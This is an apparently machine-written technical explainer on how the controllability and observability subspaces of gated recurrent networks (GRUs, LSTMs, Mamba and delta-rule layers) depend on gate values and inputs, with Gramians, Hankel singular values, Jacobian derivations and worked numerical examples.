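# How Controllability and Observability Subspaces of Gated Networks Depend on Operating Point and Input

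## What are controllability and observability subspaces, and what makes a network gated?

In control theory, a system's controllability subspace contains the internal states that inputs can produce, and its observability subspace contains the directions in the internal state that affect later outputs. Both concepts also apply to recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one position at a time and carry a hidden state, a vector or matrix of numbers, from each position to the next. The hidden state holds everything a recurrent layer retains from earlier input.

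The two subspaces matter to anyone who wants to edit a hidden state. A researcher may add a vector to the state to change the text a language model generates, or remove part of the state to save memory. Some edits fade without affecting any output because they lie in directions that no later computation uses. Other edits produce a state that no input sequence would have produced, and the network's behaviour in that state may be a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour.

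For a linear system with fixed coefficients, a few matrix formulas determine which changes to the state the input can produce and which changes affect later outputs. The coefficients of gated networks, such as LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), GRUs (gated recurrent units) and selective state-space models like Mamba, are not fixed, because these networks recompute at every position how much of the old state to keep and how much new input to add. The linear theory is still the place to start, since methods for gated networks borrow its definitions.

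### The fixed linear system

Take the system

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is a state of $N$ numbers at position $t$, $u_t$ the input and $y_t$ the output. The matrix $A$ carries the state forward, $B$ determines where inputs enter it, and $C$ determines what the output picks up.

If the state starts at zero, a single input can move it anywhere in the span of the columns of $B$. One position later, $A$ maps these directions to the columns of $AB$, then to those of $A^2B$, and after $N$ positions no new directions appear. The controllable states are therefore the linear combinations of the columns of $[B,\ AB,\ \dots,\ A^{N-1}B]$. A state $x_0$ is unobservable if, with no further input, the outputs $Cx_0$, $CAx_0$, $CA^2x_0$ and so on are all zero. Rahn (2001), in *A Balanced Truncation Primer*, derives the same two constructions in continuous time and concludes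 that only states that are both controllable and observable affect the relation between input and output.

An edit to the hidden state breaks that symmetry because it does not enter through $B$. Whether it can change the output depends only on observability, so an edit in a direction that no input reaches can still have an effect if that direction is observable. Controllability determines whether the network could have reached the edited state on its own.

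A yes-or-no classification is too coarse for most purposes, and the Gramians replace it with a graded one. They are two symmetric $N \times N$ matrices:

$$W_c = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} A^k B B^\top (A^\top)^k, \qquad W_o = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (A^\top)^k C^\top C A^k .$$

The sums converge when the system is stable, meaning that every eigenvalue of $A$ has magnitude below 1. Stopping them after a set number of positions, called the horizon, gives finite-horizon versions. Each infinite-sum Gramian also solves a linear matrix equation, which for $W_c$ is $A W_c A^\top - W_c + BB^\top = 0$, so there is no need to add up the series (Chahine, Rus and colleagues, 2025, *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*).

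The quantity $x_0^\top W_o x_0$ is the total squared output that follows from the state $x_0$, so the eigenvectors of $W_o$ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which a change of unit size produces the most output. Similarly, $x_0^\top W_c^{-1} x_0$ is the smallest total squared input that can bring the state from zero to $x_0$, so the leading eigenvectors of $W_c$ are the directions in which the state can be moved a unit distance with the least input. If the inputs are independent noise of unit variance, $W_c$ is also the covariance matrix of the state, and its leading eigenvectors are the state's leading principal components.

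A two-dimensional example shows how far the two Gramians can disagree. Let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two coordinates decay independently, and each is called a mode. Summing the series gives $W_c = \mathrm{diag}(21.1,\ 1.33)$ and $W_o = \mathrm{diag}(0,\ 1.33)$. Adding 1 to the second mode changes the outputs by 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, but adding 100 to the first mode changes no output at any later position. Judging importance by how much the state moves would still favor the first mode, because its variance under noise inputs is about sixteen times that of the second.

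Large models show a milder form of the same mismatch. Shang, Cao and Han (2026), in *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression*, recorded the hidden states of trained Mamba-2 language models with 130 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Each layer of these models contains parallel recurrences called heads. In the median head, a single direction carried 87 to 93% of the state's energy (its mean squared size) and behaved much like a constant offset. The output's energy was spread over roughly ten times as many directions.

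### Hankel singular values and balanced truncation

If we add a second output that measures the first mode at a tenth of its size, then $C = \mathrm{diag}(0.1,\ 1)$ and $W_o = \mathrm{diag}(0.053,\ 1.33)$. The first mode is now 25 times less observable than the second. Rahn warns against deleting a mode on that basis alone, because inputs can drive the state so far along a barely observable direction that its contribution to the output is no longer negligible.

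Hankel singular values combine the two measures. They are the square roots of the eigenvalues of the product of the Gramians,

$$\sigma_i = \sqrt{\lambda_i(W_c W_o)},$$

and in the leaky example they come to 1.05 for the first mode and 1.33 for the second. The mode that looked dispensable matters nearly as much as the other. In the original example, where no output picks up the first mode, its Hankel singular value is zero however hard the inputs drive it.

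Hankel singular values also do not depend on the coordinates chosen for the state, whereas the separate Gramians do. A change of basis $x \mapsto Tx$ turns $W_c$ into $T W_c T^\top$ and $W_o$ into $T^{-\top} W_o T^{-1}$. Measuring the first mode in units ten times smaller therefore makes it look a hundred times more controllable and a hundred times less observable, but leaves the eigenvalues of $W_c W_o$ unchanged. Any statement about the leading eigenvectors of a single Gramian assumes a choice of units. For a trained network, the natural choice is the network's own coordinates, because edits are made in those coordinates.

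Balanced truncation uses this freedom to shrink a system. It picks the change of basis in which both Gramians equal the same diagonal matrix, with the Hankel singular values $\sigma_i$ in decreasing order along the diagonal, and keeps the first $r$ coordinates. *Principal component analysis in linear systems* (Moore, 1981) introduced the balanced form and its use for model reduction. Chahine and colleagues state an error bound for the discrete-time case. For any input, the size of the output error is at most $2\sum_{i>r}\sigma_i$ times the size of the input, where size means the square root of the summed squares. Reducing the leaky example to one dimension gives $\sum_{i>r}\sigma_i = 1.05$, so the bound is 2.1. The true worst case is 2.0, which a long constant input approaches.

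### A subspace is a cut through a spectrum

Moore pointed out that arbitrarily small changes to a model can alter the dimension of the exact subspaces in the textbook definition. In the first example, replacing the zero in $C$ with one billionth eliminates the unobservable subspace, although the change in the output would be too small to measure. The weights of a trained network seldom contain exact zeros, so almost every direction of its state is both controllable and observable under the strict definition, which makes the definition of little use for telling directions apart. Moore instead used approximate subspaces built from the strong directions.

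The controllability and observability subspaces of rank $r$ are the spans of the $r$ leading eigenvectors of $W_c$ and $W_o$, respectively. The definitions require a choice of $r$, made either directly or by setting a share of energy to keep. Chahine and colleagues keep the smallest number of dimensions whose Hankel singular values add up to a set fraction of the total, while Shang and colleagues measure what a cut discards by the squares of those values. The two rules can disagree at the same threshold. In the leaky example, the larger value makes up 56% of the plain sum and 62% of the sum of squares, so a threshold of 60% keeps both dimensions under the plain rule but only one under the squared rule.

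The choice of eigenvalue cutoff also affects how reproducible the subspace is. Small errors in the Gramian barely tilt the subspace when the eigenvalues on either side of the cutoff are far apart, but they can replace one of its directions with one that was excluded when those eigenvalues are nearly equal.

### Comparing two subspaces

Principal angles are the standard measure of the distance between subspaces, and can be used to test whether the directions move from one sentence to the next. Let $U$ and $V$ be $N \times r$ matrices whose orthonormal columns span the two subspaces. The singular values of $U^\top V$ are the cosines of the principal angles $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_r$. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to the pairs already chosen. An angle is zero when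 the subspaces share a direction and 90 degrees when a direction in one is perpendicular to all of the other.

The mean squared cosine condenses the angles into one number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\cos^2\theta_i = \frac{1}{r}\,\lVert U^\top V\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where the last expression sums the squares of all entries of $U^\top V$. The condensation loses something. An overlap of 0.5 between two planes can mean one shared direction and one perpendicular direction, or two angles of 45 degrees.

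Two random subspaces also overlap. By symmetry, the average projection matrix $VV^\top$ of a random $r$-dimensional subspace is a multiple of the identity. Its trace is $r$, so the multiple is $r/N$, which is also the expected overlap with any fixed $r$-dimensional subspace. When $N = 128$, the expected overlap is 0.031 for $r = 4$ and 0.5 for $r = 64$, so an overlap of 0.5 indicates strong agreement only in the first case.

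Selecting coordinates to fit a subspace raises the overlap expected by chance. Shang and colleagues searched for the 64 of a Mamba-2 state's 128 coordinates that best cover the 64-dimensional subspace that balanced truncation keeps, and found an overlap of 0.69 to 0.72. The same search on a random subspace gave 0.55, above the nominal chance level of 0.5. The selected coordinates therefore do better than chance but miss more than a quarter of the subspace. The important directions in these models are largely mixtures of coordinates, so a method that scores coordinates one at a time cannot find them.

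### Gates in the GRU and the LSTM

Gates replace the fixed coefficients of the linear system with quantities that the network recomputes at each position. In the equations below, $u_t$ is again the input, and $h_t$ replaces $x_t$ as the hidden state. The symbol $\sigma$ without a subscript is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. As is usual for networks, the input $u_t$ enters the state with the same index, $h_t$.

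Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) introduced the GRU in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*. It has a reset gate $r_t$ and an update gate $z_t$:

$$r_t = \sigma(W_r u_t + U_r h_{t-1}), \qquad z_t = \sigma(W_z u_t + U_z h_{t-1}),$$

$$\tilde h_t = \tanh\!\big(W u_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1})\big), \qquad h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t)\odot \tilde h_t .$$

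A unit keeps its old value when its entry of $z_t$ is near 1 and takes the value of the candidate $\tilde h_t$ when that entry is near 0. Some later papers swap the roles of $z_t$ and $1-z_t$. The reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. Because each unit has its own gates, different units can have different time scales. Cho and colleagues got no meaningful result in preliminary experiments with a tanh unit without gates.

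The LSTM is older and has three gates: an input gate $i_t$, a forget gate $f_t$ and an output gate $o_t$. In the form without peephole connections, which are extra links from the memory cell to the gates, the equations are

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i u_t + R_i h_{t-1} + b_i), \quad f_t = \sigma(W_f u_t + R_f h_{t-1} + b_f), \quad o_t = \sigma(W_o u_t + R_o h_{t-1} + b_o),$$

$$g_t = \tanh(W_g u_t + R_g h_{t-1} + b_g), \qquad c_t = i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}, \qquad h_t = \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t.$$

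(Here $W_o$ is a weight matrix, not the observability Gramian.) The hidden state is the pair of cell state $c_t$ and output state $h_t$, so a layer of $n$ units has a state of $2n$ numbers. Other layers receive only $h_t$. A change to the cell state behind a closed output gate doesn't affect $h_t$ at that position but can affect the output later, once the gate opens, so an observability estimate for an LSTM depends heavily on the horizon.

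The forget gate was added to the LSTM in 2000, according to *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015), which notes that setting $f_t = 1$ recovers the simpler LSTM without it. With $f_t$ fixed at 1, the cell passes its old content on unchanged, so that part of the update is linear and constant. In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) compared the standard design with eight variants over 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. They found that the forget gate and the output nonlinearity were the standard design's most critical components.

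### Gates in selective state-space models

Selective state-space models look much closer to the linear system. A layer of Mamba-1, the architecture that Gu and Dao (2023) introduced in *Mamba*, consists of many channels, each with a scalar input $u_t$ and a small state of $N$ modes, typically 16. Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, writes the recurrence mode by mode. For mode $i$ of one channel,

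$$h_{t,i} = e^{\Delta_t A_i}\, h_{t-1,i} + \Delta_t B_{t,i}\, u_t, \qquad y_t = \mathrm{SiLU}(z_t)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_{t,i}\, h_{t,i} + D u_t\Big).$$

The numbers $A_i < 0$ form a diagonal state matrix, which training fixes. The timestep $\Delta_t > 0$, the write map $B_t$ and the read map $C_t$ all depend on the current input to the layer. Each channel has its own timestep, and all channels share $B_t$ and $C_t$. The term with $D$ passes the input straight to the output. (Gu and Dao define the write with the factor $(e^{\Delta_t A_i}-1)/A_i$ in place of $\Delta_t$; the two agree when $\Delta_t A_i$ is small.)

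The timestep acts as both a forget gate and an input gate. With $A_i = -1$, a timestep of 0.01 preserves 99% of the mode and admits almost no new input, whereas a timestep of 3 preserves 5%. Gu and Dao prove that the match is exact in the simplest case, which has one mode with $A = -1$, $B = 1$, and $\Delta_t = \log(1 + e^{a_t})$ for some linear function $a_t$ of the input. The decay $e^{-\Delta_t}$ then equals $1 - \sigma(a_t)$, and the recurrence becomes $h_t = (1-g_t)h_{t-1} + g_t u_t$ with $g_t = \sigma(a_t)$, which has the same form as the GRU update.

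The factor $\mathrm{SiLU}(z_t)$, where $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, is also called a gate, but it rescales the output at one position and leaves the state unchanged. Gu and Dao tested the two kinds of gating separately on a selective copying task, which requires a model to reproduce certain tokens that appear at irregular intervals among filler. A fixed, time-invariant layer with no output gate reached 18.3% accuracy, and placing a fixed layer inside the gated Mamba block raised this to 56.4%. A selective layer with no output gate reached 97.0%. Accuracy on this task therefore depends mostly on gating in the older sense, where the input controls what the state keeps. The output gate still matters for observability, since a value near zero hides the whole channel at that position.

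Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu (2024) presented in *Transformers are SSMs*, simplifies the decay further. Each head holds a matrix state $H_t$ with $P$ rows and $N$ columns, where $P$ is usually 64 or 128, and updates it by

$$H_t = a_t H_{t-1} + u_t B_t^\top, \qquad y_t = H_t C_t + D \odot u_t, \qquad a_t = e^{\Delta_t A} .$$

Here $u_t$ is a vector of $P$ numbers, $A$ is a single negative number for each head, and $B_t$ includes the timestep. One scalar $a_t$ between 0 and 1 therefore shrinks the head's entire state. Heads share the write and read maps, either across the whole layer or within groups. An output gate $\mathrm{SiLU}(z_t)$ multiplies $y_t$, as in Mamba-1, and a normalisation step follows.

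In both Mamba versions, the decay, write and read maps depend only on the layer's input, so for a given input sequence, a change to the state produces an exactly proportional change in $y_t$. In Mamba-2, this proportionality is lost at the normalisation step after the output gate, which is nonlinear and mixes the contributions of different modes. In the GRU and the LSTM, the gates also depend on $h_{t-1}$, so editing the hidden state changes the coefficients that carry the edit forward.

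The Gramians of a fixed linear system depend only on its weights, so anyone who has $A$, $B$ and $C$ can compute them without running the system. In a gated network, they also depend on the input. Shang and colleagues note that neither Gramian has a closed form for a trained selective model, and that the error bound of balanced truncation does not carry over. Freezing the gates at typical values is a poor substitute, and Mamba-2 is the clearest example. With constant $a$ and $B$, the reachable directions $B$, $aB$, $a^2B$ and so on are all multiples of one vector, so inputs could move each row of the state only along a single line. In the trained models that Shang and colleagues examined, successive write vectors had a cosine of only 0.51 to 0.54 with each other. Nearly all of the controllability subspace of such a head comes from the variation of $B_t$ over the sequence, which depends on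 the text as well as the weights.

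## Why does a gate make these directions move?

A gate multiplies one changing quantity by another. In the GRU's product $z_t \odot h_{t-1}$, a small change to the old state is multiplied by $z_t$. Because $z_t$ also depends on the old state, the same change alters the gate and rescales everything the gate multiplies. The derivatives that replace the fixed matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ therefore vary with the values of the gate and the old state.

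These derivatives are the state Jacobian $A_t = \partial h_t/\partial h_{t-1}$, the input Jacobian $B_t = \partial h_t/\partial u_t$ and the output Jacobian $C_t = \partial y_t/\partial h_t$. A small change $\delta$ to the state at position $t$ becomes $A_{t+k}\cdots A_{t+1}\delta$ after $k$ positions and changes the output at position $t+k$ by $C_{t+k}A_{t+k}\cdots A_{t+1}\delta$. A small change $\epsilon$ to the input at position $t$ changes the state by $B_t\epsilon$, which then propagates in the same way.

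### The GRU, term by term

Let $D(v)$ be the diagonal matrix with the vector $v$ on its diagonal, and let $z_t' = z_t\odot(1-z_t)$ and $r_t' = r_t\odot(1-r_t)$ be the slopes of the two gates. Differentiating the GRU update gives

$$A_t = \underbrace{D(z_t)}_{\text{copy}} + \underbrace{D\big((1-z_t)\odot(1-\tilde h_t^2)\big)\,U\big[D(r_t) + D(h_{t-1}\odot r_t')\,U_r\big]}_{\text{candidate}} + \underbrace{D\big((h_{t-1}-\tilde h_t)\odot z_t'\big)\,U_z}_{\text{gate sensitivity}} .$$

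*Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs* (Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab, 2020) gives the same expression. *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (Livi, 2025) derives it with $z_t$ as the share of new content, which swaps $z_t$ and $1-z_t$.

The copy term is diagonal, so it keeps each unit's content in that unit, but even on its own it can change which directions last. If two units have update gates of 0.9 and 0.2 for three positions, the copy term shrinks a change of size 1 to 0.73 in the first unit and 0.008 in the second. If a different sentence swaps the gate values, the change in the second unit lasts longer.

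The candidate term mixes units through $U$, and the reset gate sets how strongly each old value contributes. The inner part of the candidate term, which contains $U_r$, arises because the old state also changes the reset gate.

The gate-sensitivity term depends on the gap between the old value and the candidate. With an old value of 0.8, a candidate of −0.6 and a gate at 0.5, the coefficient in front of that unit's row of $U_z$ is $1.4 \times 0.25 = 0.35$. If the old value equals the candidate, the coefficient is zero, because mixing two equal numbers gives the same result in any proportion. This happens in every unit at a fixed point, where the state no longer changes. Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2020) note in *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* that the corresponding term in their continuous-time network appears only when the state varies in time. Linearising a GRU at its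 fixed points therefore omits the update gate's sensitivity, although a network that is processing text is seldom at a fixed point.

The input Jacobian has no copy term:

$$B_t = D\big((1-z_t)\odot(1-\tilde h_t^2)\big)\big[W + U D(h_{t-1}\odot r_t')\,W_r\big] + D\big((h_{t-1}-\tilde h_t)\odot z_t'\big)\,W_z .$$

Inputs can push the state by changing the candidate or by changing how far the state moves towards it. The second effect is easiest to see in a simpler network with one update gate for the whole layer. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Livi, 2025) shows that the gate-sensitivity part of this network's state Jacobian has rank one. This is because the gate responds to a single weighted sum of the state's entries, and a change in the gate can move the state only along the line between its old value and the candidate. That line depends on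 the current state and candidate, so the same weights give a different controllable direction at a different operating point. With a separate gate for each unit, the gate-sensitivity part is not limited to one direction.

### The LSTM's joint state

An LSTM carries both $c_t$ and $h_t$, so its state Jacobian has four blocks. Let $e_t = o_t\odot(1-\tanh^2 c_t)$ be the rate at which a small change in the cell reaches the output state, and collect the ways in which $h_{t-1}$ affects the cell in

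$$K_t = \underbrace{D(c_{t-1}\odot f_t')R_f}_{\text{via forget gate}} + \underbrace{D\big(i_t\odot(1-g_t^2)\big)R_g}_{\text{via candidate}} + \underbrace{D(g_t\odot i_t')R_i}_{\text{via input gate}} .$$

With the cell first and the output state second,

$$A_t = \begin{pmatrix} D(f_t) & K_t \\ D(e_t\odot f_t) & D(\tanh c_t\odot o_t')R_o + D(e_t)K_t \end{pmatrix}.$$

The input Jacobian is the second column of blocks with the input weights $W_f, W_g, W_i, W_o$ in place of the recurrent weights.

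The forget gate's value appears in the first column, where it sets how much of the old cell content is kept. Its slope appears in $K_t$, multiplied by the old cell content. Because that content can exceed 1, this term can be larger than the others. For a cell value of 5 and a forget gate at 0.9, the coefficient is $5\times0.09=0.45$, whereas the input gate's coefficient never exceeds 0.25.

Without peephole connections, the gates at position $t$ do not depend on $c_{t-1}$. Editing $c_{t-1}$ alone therefore changes $c_t$ by exactly $f_t$ times the edit. The edit first affects the gates at position $t+1$, through $h_t$.

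Saturation removes some of these terms. The entries below apply unit by unit.

| Saturated quantity | What vanishes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| GRU update gate near 1 | Candidate and gate-sensitivity terms, and the whole response to the input | An exact copy |
| GRU update gate near 0 | Copy and gate-sensitivity terms | The candidate term |
| GRU reset gate near 0 | The unit's contribution to the candidate | The unit's effect on the gates |
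| GRU reset gate near 1 | The reset gate's sensitivity | The unit's full contribution to the candidate |
| GRU candidate near ±1 | The candidate term | Copy and gate-sensitivity terms |
| LSTM forget gate near 1 | The forget gate's sensitivity | A full copy of the cell |
| LSTM forget gate near 0 | The old cell's content and the forget gate's sensitivity | New writing only |
| LSTM input gate near 0 | The candidate and input-gate routes | The forget gate's routes |
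| LSTM output gate near 0 | The whole response of $h_t$ | The response of the cell |
| LSTM cell far from 0 | The route from the cell to $h_t$ | The output gate's own sensitivity |

The controllability and observability subspaces can differ widely. For example, when a GRU unit's update gate is near 1, no input can move the unit at that position, but an edit to the unit persists unchanged and may affect a later output.

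A saturated gate is insensitive only to small changes. It can still be near 1 for one word and near 0 for the next, and a large enough edit can switch it between the two. The LSTM's outer tanh behaves similarly. With the output gate fully open and a cell value of 3, about 1% of a small change to the cell reaches $h_t$, but resetting the cell to zero changes $h_t$ by 0.995.

### Slow directions and products of Jacobians

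Researchers studied random networks before they could compare these directions across inputs in trained ones. Can and colleagues drew the weights of GRUs and LSTMs from Gaussian distributions and used random matrix theory to find the eigenvalues of the state Jacobian in large networks. An eigenvalue near 1 marks a slow mode, a direction in which a small change decays slowly.

As the recurrent weights into the GRU's update gate grow, the gate behaves more like a switch and more eigenvalues gather near 1. In the limit of a perfect switch, the share of eigenvalues at exactly 1 equals the share of update gates that keep their unit's old value, which is half when the biases are zero. The LSTM's forget gate does the same for half of the cell coordinates. The GRU's reset gate and the LSTM's input and output gates mainly affect the largest eigenvalue in magnitude, which grows roughly with the square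 root of the variation in those gates.

Later work on continuous-time networks supported this account. *Emergence of robust memory manifolds* (2021) also counts slow modes by the share of units whose gates hold their content. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a matching build-up in the Lyapunov exponents, which measure the average growth or decay of a perturbation over a long run, so the slow modes are not just an artefact of examining one position at a time.

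The theory predicts how many slow modes a random network has, but not that they stay in place. In the switch limit, they belong to the units that are holding their content at that moment, so a different input can move them to other units without changing their number. Training can also change the slow modes. Can and colleagues argued that large networks stay close to their initial weights, but their training results were only preliminary.

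Over several positions, what matters is a product of different Jacobians, and the eigenvalues of the factors do not determine it. Livi splits each state Jacobian into a retention part $T_t$ and a remainder $R_t$ that mixes units. For the GRU, $T_t = D(z_t)$. The first-order expansion is

$$A_t\cdots A_{s+1} \approx T_{t:s} + \sum_{p=s+1}^{t} T_{t:p}\,R_p\,T_{p-1:s},$$

where $T_{t:s}$ is the product of the retention parts after position $s$ up to position $t$. In the first term, a change stays in its own unit throughout. In each term of the sum, it waits in one unit, crosses to others at position $p$, and waits again. The one-step Jacobians are exact, but the expansion drops every path with two or more crossings, so it is reliable only when mixing is weak over the whole stretch.

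Along the leading path from the cell at $s$ to the output state at $t$, an LSTM multiplies a change in each unit by $o_t(1-\tanh^2 c_t)\prod_j f_j$. If the forget gate is 0.95 at each of 20 positions, the cell retains about 36% of the change. If $c_t$ is near zero and $o_t$ is 0.1, about 3.6% of the original change reaches $h_t$.

Livi defines a time scale for each unit from the diagonal of the expansion and discards the off-diagonal entries. Those entries turn a direction by moving content between units, so a list of time scales cannot replace an estimate of the subspace.

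A test in Livi's earlier paper shows another limit of simple gate products. In networks trained to add two marked numbers, Livi compared the measured decay of sensitivity with a product of the gates $g_t$ that set the share of new content. The fitted exponent, which would be 1 if the two agreed, was 0.23 to 0.30 with one shared gate and 0.45 to 0.49 with a gate per unit. Sensitivity therefore decayed much more slowly than the product, as expected, because the product leaves out the copied share $1-g_t$, which the later paper uses instead.

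### Selective layers are linear in their own state

In a Mamba-1 channel, the state Jacobian is the diagonal matrix with entries $e^{\Delta_t A_i}$, which do not depend on the previous state. Suppose a researcher adds $\delta$ to the state at position $t$ and leaves every input to the layer unchanged. The edited and unedited runs write the same content, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and the change in the output is

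$$\delta y_{t+k} = \mathrm{SiLU}(z_{t+k})\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_{t+k,i}\; e^{A_i(\Delta_{t+1}+\dots+\Delta_{t+k})}\,\delta_i .$$

Here $z_{t+k}$ is the output gate's input, not a GRU update gate. The formula is exact for $\delta$ of any size and does not depend on the state's value before the edit.

The edit's effect on the output depends on the text. For a mode with $A_i=-1$, a hundred tokens with timesteps of 0.01 leave 37% of the edit. If one of those tokens has a timestep of 3 instead, 2% remains. The read map and the output gate at the last position determine how much of the remainder reaches the output.

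In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) call a recurrence affine when its state Jacobian does not depend on the state. They compared affine and state-dependent networks trained to track the running product of permutations of three objects. They added noise to the state at step 20, then ran the clean and noisy copies on the same inputs. In a network whose gates depended only on the token, the two copies had the same gates, and the gap between their states grew. In Mamba, the gap shrank through the model's general decay. In a network whose gates also depended on the state, the gap fell by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps.

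Chung and colleagues also prove that the contrast has a structural cause. Some input sequences should return every tracked state to itself. If an affine network does this exactly, its map over the sequence acts as the identity on all the directions that separate those states, so it cannot shrink an error along any of them. A state-dependent network can return each state to itself and still pull nearby points towards it. A GRU or LSTM may therefore absorb a small edit that a selective layer would carry forward in proportion to its size. The experiments used small networks and artificial tasks, so they are stronger evidence for the mechanism than for its importance in language models.

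### How size dependence returns

The exact linearity of a selective layer holds for a single layer with fixed inputs. In a stack, editing one layer changes its output, which is part of the input from which the next layer computes its timestep, write map and read map. Bhattacharya found that, for this reason, exact per-layer formulas for the effect of removing modes do not add up to an exact formula for the whole network.

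In the one-mode recurrence, the nonlinearity arises through the decay factor $1-\sigma(a_t)$, which is 0.5 at $a_t=0$. If an edit in the layer below raises or lowers $a_t$ by 2 from there, a linear estimate predicts decay factors of 0 and 1, but the true values are 0.12 and 0.88. The linear estimate is almost exact for an edit a tenth as large.

When the text is fixed, an edit in one layer affects only the layers above it and leaves that layer's inputs unchanged. During free generation, the edit can change a token, and then every layer, including the edited one, receives different input from the next position on. If the model always picks the most probable token, a small edit may leave the text unchanged while a slightly larger one changes a word, so the effect of the edit can jump as its size increases. A sweep over perturbation sizes can therefore look linear on a fixed text but fail to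 predict what the same edit does during generation.

### Changing the signal or changing the token

"Sensitivity to the input" has two meanings in a selective layer. An experimenter can change the signal $u_t$ that a channel writes while keeping the write map $B_t$ and the timestep fixed. Alternatively, the experimenter can change the token, which alters $u_t$, $B_t$, $C_t$ and $\Delta_t$ together. To first order, the change in mode $i$ is

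$$dh_{t,i} = \Delta_t B_{t,i}\,du_t + \Delta_t u_t\,dB_{t,i} + \big(A_i e^{\Delta_t A_i}h_{t-1,i} + B_{t,i}u_t\big)\,d\Delta_t .$$

Changing the signal alone leaves only the first term, so each channel's state can move only along $B_t$. Changing the token brings in the other two. The write map can turn towards modes that the old token did not write to, and a change in timestep can erase stored content. (The change in $C_t$ affects what the output picks up but not the state.)

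Suppose two modes have $A_i=-1$, a write map of $(1,0)$, a signal of 1, a timestep of 1 and an old state of $(0,5)$. Raising the signal by 0.1 moves the state by $(0.1,0)$. If the new token also raises the timestep by 0.1, the first mode gains another 0.1 and the second loses about 0.18. Changing the signal alone cannot move the second mode, so an experiment that only scales the written signal can miss directions in which an ordinary change of word moves the state. In Mamba, a word also affects the next few positions through a short convolution that comes before the recurrence.

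For changes that are not small, Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, give an exact split of the gap between two runs. They use the exact form of the write that Gu and Dao define. For one mode with decay $a_t=e^{\Delta_t A_i}$, let $q_t = B_{t,i}u_t/|A_i|$ be the value the state would settle at if the input stayed constant, and mark the second run with a hat. Then

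$$h_t-\hat h_t = a_t(h_{t-1}-\hat h_{t-1}) + (1-a_t)(q_t-\hat q_t) + (a_t-\hat a_t)(\hat h_{t-1}-\hat q_t).$$

The three terms come, in order, from the earlier gap, the change in written content and the change in timestep. Like the GRU's gate sensitivity, the third term is a change in the gate times the gap between old and new content, but in a selective layer only the input can change the gate. The written content still combines the signal with the write map, so separating the two sensitivities requires splitting $q_t-\hat q_t$ further.

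Humphries and Midgley also show that the effect of timestep changes on a single mode cannot build up without limit. If two runs start from the same state, their settling values agree and never exceed $M$ in size, and their timesteps differ by at most about 10% (0.1 on a log scale), the gap between their states stays below $0.21M$ at any sequence length. Some inputs bring it close to $0.10M$, so the bound is fairly tight. But the bounds they built from it for whole Mamba blocks were more than five orders of magnitude above the largest changes they found with their attacks, so the response of a block still has to be measured.

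### Which transitions can turn a stored direction?

The form of the state Jacobian limits how later tokens can change an edit. A Mamba-2 head multiplies its whole state by one number, so an edit shrinks but keeps its direction. Mamba-1 shrinks each mode at its own rate, which can turn an edit without moving content between modes. With decays of 0.9 and 0.5, for example, an edit that starts at 45 degrees between two modes is within 10 degrees of the slower-decaying one after three positions. Diagonal transitions also commute, so swapping two of them does not change their combined effect on what the state already holds (*Streaming Recurrent Memory*, 2026).

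Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer in several recent language models, has a non-diagonal transition. Each token supplies a unit-length key $k_t$, a decay $\alpha_t$ and an update rate $\beta_t$, and the layer multiplies each column of its matrix state by

$$A_t=\alpha_t(I-\beta_t k_tk_t^\top).$$

*MIRA* (2026) derives that each step multiplies content along the key by $\alpha_t(1-\beta_t)$ and content perpendicular to it by $\alpha_t$. With $\alpha_t=0.95$ and $\beta_t=0.8$, a stored vector at 45 degrees to the key turns by 34 degrees in one step. The response is still exactly linear in the state when the inputs are fixed, because $\alpha_t$, $\beta_t$ and the key all come from the token.

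Rotating a plane turns every vector in it by the same angle, which is a stronger property than turning one vector and requires complex eigenvalues. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that Gated DeltaNet's transition is symmetric and so has only real eigenvalues. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) gives each coordinate its own decay, which generally breaks the symmetry, but its eigenvalues remain real as long as the decays are not negative. Complex KDA allows decays between −1 and 1 and update rates up to 2. One step can then flip the sign of a coordinate and reflect the result across another line, and these two reflections make a rotation. If the key is halfway between two axes, the rotation is 90 degrees.

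| Transition | Example | Effect of one step on a stored direction | Does the order of steps matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number for the whole state | Mamba-2 | Shrinks it without turning it | No |
| Real diagonal | Mamba-1 | Tilts it towards slower modes | No |
| Complex diagonal | Mamba-3 | Can rotate it within fixed planes | No |
| Scalar decay with a key | Gated DeltaNet | Tilts it away from the key | Generally yes |
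| Signed diagonal decay with a key | Complex KDA | Can rotate it in a plane set partly by the key | Generally yes |

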